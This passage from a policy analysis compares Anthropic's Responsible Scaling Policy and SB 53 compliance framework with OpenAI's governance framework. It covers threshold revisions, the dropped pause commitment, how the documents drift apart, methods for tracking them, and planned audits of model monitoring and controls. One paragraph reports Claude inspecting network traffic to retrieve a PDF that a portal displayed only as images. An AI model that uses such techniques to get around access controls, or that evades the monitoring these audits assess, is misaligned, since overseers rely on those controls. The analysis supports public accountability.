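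Some of these changes strengthened the policy. Before April 29, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about outside reviewers, and now the Trust must approve them. Others are harder to classify. Anthropic's February text set the threshold for novel weapons at damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has been damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must also be able to replace a world-leading specialist. The new threshold covers less destructive weapons, but it may exclude a model that helps a capable team without replacing a specialist of that level.

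Version 3.4 also weakened some commitments and strengthened another. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold its regular internal clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information, though all staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions. It also allowed a report to describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Finally, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public text, which it said it had already done in its previous report.

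Anthropic's descriptions of its policy changes do not always reflect their importance. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the April revisions "minor" and said that neither significantly changed the substance. But in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". Under SB 53, a company also decides for itself whether a change is material, but the Attorney General can challenge that decision.

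### The moving threshold

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on such a judgment. In February, Anthropic would have reached it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic introduced the two alternatives it still uses: full replacement of its research staff, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic only had to "observe or expect" the doubling for it to count.

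In July, Anthropic made the second alternative harder to meet. The pace must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

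Anthropic was already close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low on July 15, one week after the July wording took effect, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

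On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The April revision made this possible by adding the word "expect". The February wording would have required a particular model with the required ability. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

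There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid the threshold. It explained both revisions publicly, and the April one made it easier to act early. But the definition affects when Anthropic must get outside review, which is mandatory if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past this threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold through its general pace rather than through a named model, so it is unclear whether its next report will trigger that rule. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide.

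Anthropic may also change the RSP again. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company warned in an earlier version of the filing, dated November 2, that it might rewrite the policy.

Part of Anthropic's plan for this threshold can change without any amendment to the RSP. The plan draws on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the RSP does not require the board to approve changes to the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 19 the company removed a goal to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. It had completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic archives the old wording, so this change is easy to follow. If it lowered an unfinished goal, it would have to report the change in its next Risk Report.

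### The dropped commitment to pause

Until February 2026, the RSP contained what Anthropic called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to stop training or deploying it.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company had also found it "overly rigid" to list in advance the exact controls future models would need. It retained a promise to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, and in April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

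GovAI worried about the effect on competitors but still preferred honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. This argument is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. But a promise can also change what a company does, because breaking it is embarrassing and keeping it requires preparation. Anthropic describes this "forcing function" as a past success of the RSP and now hopes the Roadmap's goals will have the same effect.

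Suppose the commitment had been in the FCF instead. From January 1, 2026, California could have sought a penalty if Anthropic had trained or released such a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could still have removed the commitment on February 24 without asking anyone. Because the change would almost certainly have been material, Anthropic would have had until March 26 to publish the new FCF and a justification.

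Anthropic did most of this voluntarily. It published the new RSP on the day it took effect and explained its reasons in a separate post. SB 53 requires a developer to justify the change but sets no standard for how good the reasons must be, so Anthropic's account of the competitive problem would probably have been enough to justify dropping the commitment.

The law might have required a fuller account of the other changes. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to Anthropic's post for a summary, while the entry for the much smaller version 3.4 describes five changes. The rewrite removed the list of emerging capabilities and the security audit commitments. If these had been in the FCF and their removal was material, the Attorney General could have argued that Anthropic had to justify each removal.

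The public does not know whether the FCF contained a similar commitment in February. When Anthropic announced the first version, it did not say whether reaching a capability tier would make it pause. Because it has withdrawn the earlier texts, outsiders cannot check whether it changed the FCF in response to the new RSP. If the FCF did promise a pause, Anthropic would have remained bound by that promise in California until it amended the FCF, even after rewriting the RSP.

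Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The old commitment also covered training. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies now need to slow down.

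Anthropic therefore did not need a binding promise in order to pause. If the pause is not in the FCF, Anthropic can end it on any day without giving a reason, whereas the FCF would require it to meet the stated conditions or publish an amendment with a justification. Amodei writes that he hopes to "formalize" the company's recent voluntary steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap now includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Anthropic has not said whether any of this will go into the FCF.

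### How the two texts drift apart

A company that revises either its framework or its voluntary safety policy has no general duty under SB 53 to revise the other. The Act's rules on updates do not mention voluntary policies, and the yearly review covers only the framework. Two documents that match when published can therefore differ a month later.

The effect depends on whether the voluntary policy becomes stricter or looser. Suppose both documents require safety tests every three months, and the company then changes the interval in the voluntary policy to six months, as Anthropic did with its evaluation interval in 2024. Staff who follow the new policy will violate the framework the first time they skip a three-month test. The company therefore has a strong reason to amend the framework quickly, and must justify the amendment if the change is material.

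If the company changes the voluntary policy to require tests every month instead of every three months, staff who follow it will still comply with the framework. The company can leave the three-month interval in the framework so that it can return to it later without a public justification. The law therefore pushes a company to weaken its framework when its practice weakens, but not to strengthen it when its practice improves.

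Anthropic aligned the FCF's tier for automated research with the threshold in RSP 3.4. If Anthropic redefines that threshold again without updating the FCF, it will have to apply two definitions to the same models. The RSP does not require Anthropic to keep the two definitions the same.

OpenAI has given itself a limited duty to keep its documents consistent. It commits in the FGF to keeping that document up to date with its "policies and procedures with respect to" SB 53 and the EU Code, and says it will update it as its processes change. California could enforce these promises because they are in the FGF. OpenAI could argue that the PF is its own approach and not a policy "with respect to" either set of rules. That argument would be weaker where the FGF relies on the PF, as it does for details of deployment governance.

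OpenAI plans to revise the PF, which could make parts of the FGF outdated. The FGF's third tier for cyber offense closely follows the PF's Critical threshold, and its governance section refers readers to an appendix of the PF. If OpenAI rewrites the threshold or moves the appendix, the FGF will contain an outdated definition or a reference that no longer works. California law requires OpenAI to complete its first yearly assessment of the FGF by January 1, 2027. OpenAI has promised to consider then whether the FGF is still adequate, but it has not promised to compare the two documents.

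## How outsiders can follow both documents

A company's compliance framework and voluntary policy can diverge without any announcement, so outsiders need dated copies of both to notice. Anthropic makes dated copies of its RSP easy to get, but those of its FCF are hard to get. Anyone can download OpenAI's FGF, but only one version is known, so outsiders can't yet compare versions.

### Getting the texts

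Anthropic keeps old versions of the RSP on a public page, with notes on what changed. In late May 2026, the page had eight versions, from 1.0 to 3.3. Four came with a redline, a copy that marks the words added and removed since the previous version. Version 3.0 had no redline, but it was a complete rewrite, so one would have helped little.

The FCF is on a separate portal. In January 2026, a reader reported that the portal offered no easy way to download the document or copy its text, apparently because it displayed the pages as images. The reader then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to examine the page's network traffic, and Claude found an ordinary PDF. The portal still limited copying of version 2, the July 2026 text that Zhu examined.

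SB 53 probably allows a company to publish its framework in a format that readers can't download or copy. The section reproduced by Public.Law requires the company to publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but does not mention downloading or copying. The format still matters because search engines, screen readers and software for comparing versions generally need text.

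The older FCF texts are a bigger problem because Anthropic withdrew them, and readers now have only the changelog's descriptions. SB 53 does not require a company to keep a superseded framework online. The Act's five-year retention rule covers only redacted information, which the company does not have to make public.

OpenAI publishes the FGF as a PDF. The May 2026 copy has no version number or changelog, although it includes a promise by OpenAI to record material updates in a changelog. If OpenAI replaced the file at the same address, a reader who had not saved the old copy might have to rely on OpenAI's description of the change.

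| | RSP | FCF | FGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | PDF | Portal that limits copying | PDF |
| Versions | Nine by July 2026 | Four by July 2026 | One known |
| Older texts online | Yes | No; Anthropic withdrew them | No older text known |
| Redlines | For some versions | None known | None known |
| Changelog | Yes | Yes | Promised for material updates |

### What the public cannot see

Under SB 53, a company decides for itself which parts of its framework it may redact. The permitted reasons include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and complying with another law. The company must generally describe what it removed, so a reader should at least learn that something is missing. The Act does not require any agency to check redactions routinely, though the Attorney General could presumably seek the full text in an investigation.

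A company can also keep details private by leaving them out of its framework. In the FGF, OpenAI refers to two internal plans, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents, but summarises only the first. Leaving out the second is not a redaction, so OpenAI does not have to explain it as one. The full version of OpenAI's European framework is also unavailable to the public, because only the EU's AI Office is entitled to it.

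The least visible documents concern models that companies use internally. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. California's public records law does not apply to them, so a journalist could not obtain one through a records request.

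The Act does not stop a company from publishing its own account of these risks. Anthropic publishes some of this information in its Risk Reports, which cover certain internal models. The voluntary policy may therefore give the public more information about internal use than the law does.

Reports of critical safety incidents are confidential too, but from January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly public report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. These yearly reports could show that incidents are becoming more common without revealing which company had them. The Act does not require a similar public report on the internal-use summaries.

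Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, through a channel the office must provide. The office must review the reports that developers file, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Indexes, archives and page monitoring

METR's index, *Published company policies*, is the most convenient starting point for voluntary policies. It lists all nine versions of the RSP but not the FCF. The index grew out of the Seoul commitments, which may explain its focus on voluntary policies. An earlier edition from December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed one document for each of twelve companies, including the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI. It also named six companies and institutes that had signed the commitments but published no safety framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

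AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, is more useful for reading SB 53 than for following the RSP. It offers plain-text copies with summaries and subject tags, but warns that these are unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* is dated October 15, 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, and Anthropic has issued seven versions since then. AGORA also labels the policy "Enacted", as it does SB 53, so a hurried reader could mistake a voluntary policy for law.

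Automated monitoring services check a web page repeatedly and record any difference in its text, to catch changes that people would miss. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) for the FGF tracks OpenAI's eight-sentence announcement page, not the 20-page PDF that contains the commitments. It has 22 entries after its first snapshot on July 4, 2026, the latest on September 30.

ConductAtlas produces false alarms. On August 27, it recorded that OpenAI had added an article about the Hugging Face incident to its "framework", and by September 7 it had twice recorded the article's removal. OpenAI had only changed the page's list of suggested reading. The other changes ConductAtlas describes are equally minor, such as a loading message that appeared and disappeared.

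A missed change would be more serious. If OpenAI replaced the PDF and left the announcement alone, this monitor would probably record nothing.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the time of each capture and a hash of the text before and after the change. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Anyone who applied the same method to the PDF could detect a new version and later show that a saved copy was unaltered.

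### The study with 65 criteria

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

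A company could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that its policy did not mention the subject. The researchers gave lower scores to wording such as "we may consider" than to "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

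Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers held a young field to the standards of industries that have managed risk for decades.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They checked whether a policy described a process but did not assess how well the process would work. Scoring involved enough judgment that the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

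For Anthropic, the researchers graded version 2.2 of the RSP. They knew about the FCF but chose the RSP because they considered it more comprehensive. The FGF did not exist at the time of the assessment. The study therefore does not grade either company's compliance framework, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of the RSP that the researchers graded.

The study presents safety frameworks as a way for legislators and the public to hold companies to account, but in Anthropic's case it graded the document that California cannot enforce. The study's criteria are public, so anyone could apply them to the FCF and the FGF. OpenAI would probably lose marks for writing in the FGF that it "may" seek outside input.

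Readers of other rankings should also check which document the grade is based on. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a fairly detailed framework that includes "commitments for third-party audits". That could refer to the outside reviews of Risk Reports under the RSP or to the independent security reviews described in the FCF. Only the FCF's statement would be enforceable under SB 53.

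| Source | Voluntary policies | Compliance frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's index | All nine versions of the RSP | No FCF listed under Anthropic |
| AGORA | RSP from October 2024 | Holds SB 53 itself |
| ConductAtlas | Summarises some system cards that cite the RSP | Follows the FGF's announcement page, not its text |
| SaferAI's study | Scores RSP 2.2 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Scores neither the FCF nor the FGF |
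| Zhu's study of revisions | Compares versions of the RSP | Examines version 2 of the FCF |

### A procedure for tracking a commitment

A reader can follow both documents without special tools, but has to start before the next revision appears.

1. **Identify the designated text.** Look for a direct statement that a document is the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI makes this statement in the FGF's introduction, and Anthropic made it when it announced the FCF. If a company has made no such statement, a reader can ask. SB 53 requires every transparency report to include a way for people to contact the developer, although it does not require the developer to answer.
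2. **Save dated copies of both documents.** Record the version number, the effective date and the date of the copy. If a portal blocks downloads, take screenshots of every page. A copy in a public web archive is better evidence than a private file, because nobody can accuse the reader of having edited it.
3. **Map each commitment.** Note whether it appears in the compliance framework, the voluntary policy or both, and copy the exact wording from each. "Will" in one document and "may" in the other should count as a difference.
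4. **Compare each new version with the last one.** Redlines help, but the definitions need as much attention as the promises. A company can change what a promise requires by redefining one of its terms.
5. **Check the system card.** Find out which document, and which version of it, the company used to test the model. Save the card as well, because companies correct them. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026 and was still correcting it in June.

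### The procedure applied to automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is a good test case because it appears in both documents and Anthropic has changed it repeatedly. Outsiders can follow Anthropic's commitment to assess whether its models have reached the threshold.

Anthropic confirmed on its Transparency Hub in July 2026 that the FCF is the designated text, so readers should save version 2 of the FCF from the portal, along with RSP 3.4.

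The next step is to work out which document each part of the commitment belongs to. The definition belongs to both, because the FCF's tier for automated research is aligned with the threshold in RSP 3.4. The promise to publish Risk Reports belongs to the RSP. The reader would then look in the FCF for any safeguards that Anthropic attaches to the tier, because those are the ones California could enforce.

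The RSP's versions are easy to compare. In March 2025, Anthropic split its existing threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI development. After Anthropic rewrote the threshold in February 2026, readers pointed out that its wording about compressing two years of AI progress into one could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers.

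The two readings differ because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might not double the overall pace. The redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 and the accompanying note show that the company chose the reading based on the pace of progress. Readers can compare that text with version 3.4 to see how the July revision made this part of the threshold harder to reach.

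The same comparison is not possible for the FCF unless the reader saved the earlier versions.

According to the system card, Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.8 under RSP 3.3, which still used the April definition of the threshold. A model evaluated under version 3.4 faces the July definition. If Anthropic reported that neither model had reached the threshold, the two results would be based on different definitions. Noting the policy version beside each result helps readers keep track of this difference.

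The reader now has a nearly complete history of the voluntary threshold, but only one copy of the enforceable threshold. That copy will be more valuable if Anthropic revises the FCF and withdraws the current text.

### What outside reviewers examine

Most existing outside reviews concern the voluntary policy or general security standards. Under the RSP, procedural reviewers check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy, and reviewers of its Risk Reports examine its evidence and reasoning about risk. Either group might find a problem that also breaches the FCF, especially where the two documents overlap, but looking for one is not part of their job under the RSP.

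In the FGF, OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" meant to ensure that its risk management follows the document, and presents them as part of its internal governance. Outside auditors assess OpenAI's information security under standards such as ISO 27001, and Anthropic has a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. These auditors check a company against the standard, so a certificate does not show that the company kept its promises about catastrophic risk.

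The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will add another group of auditors. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The article closely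 follows the accord's text and does not mention SB 53 or any company's safety framework.

An auditor could therefore do everything the accord calls for without opening the FCF or the FGF. If OpenAI had an internal rule that staff must review every monitoring alert within an hour, the auditor could test whether they do, even though the rule is in neither of OpenAI's public documents. But the auditor might never check a promise in the FGF that is unrelated to monitoring, such as documenting why a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

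The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced that each company had until December 31, 2026 to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also announce a plan for their technical controls by that date. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance with the accord by then.

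The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The auditors will report to the board committee, and the published descriptions of the accord do not mention a duty to release their findings.

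A company could ask its auditor to check whether it follows its compliance framework. This would give California its first regular outside check of that kind, before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. But if the auditor found that the company had broken a promise in its framework, the finding would be evidence that the company violated SB 53. An audit of internal controls alone would create less legal risk, so companies have a reason to leave the framework out of the audit.
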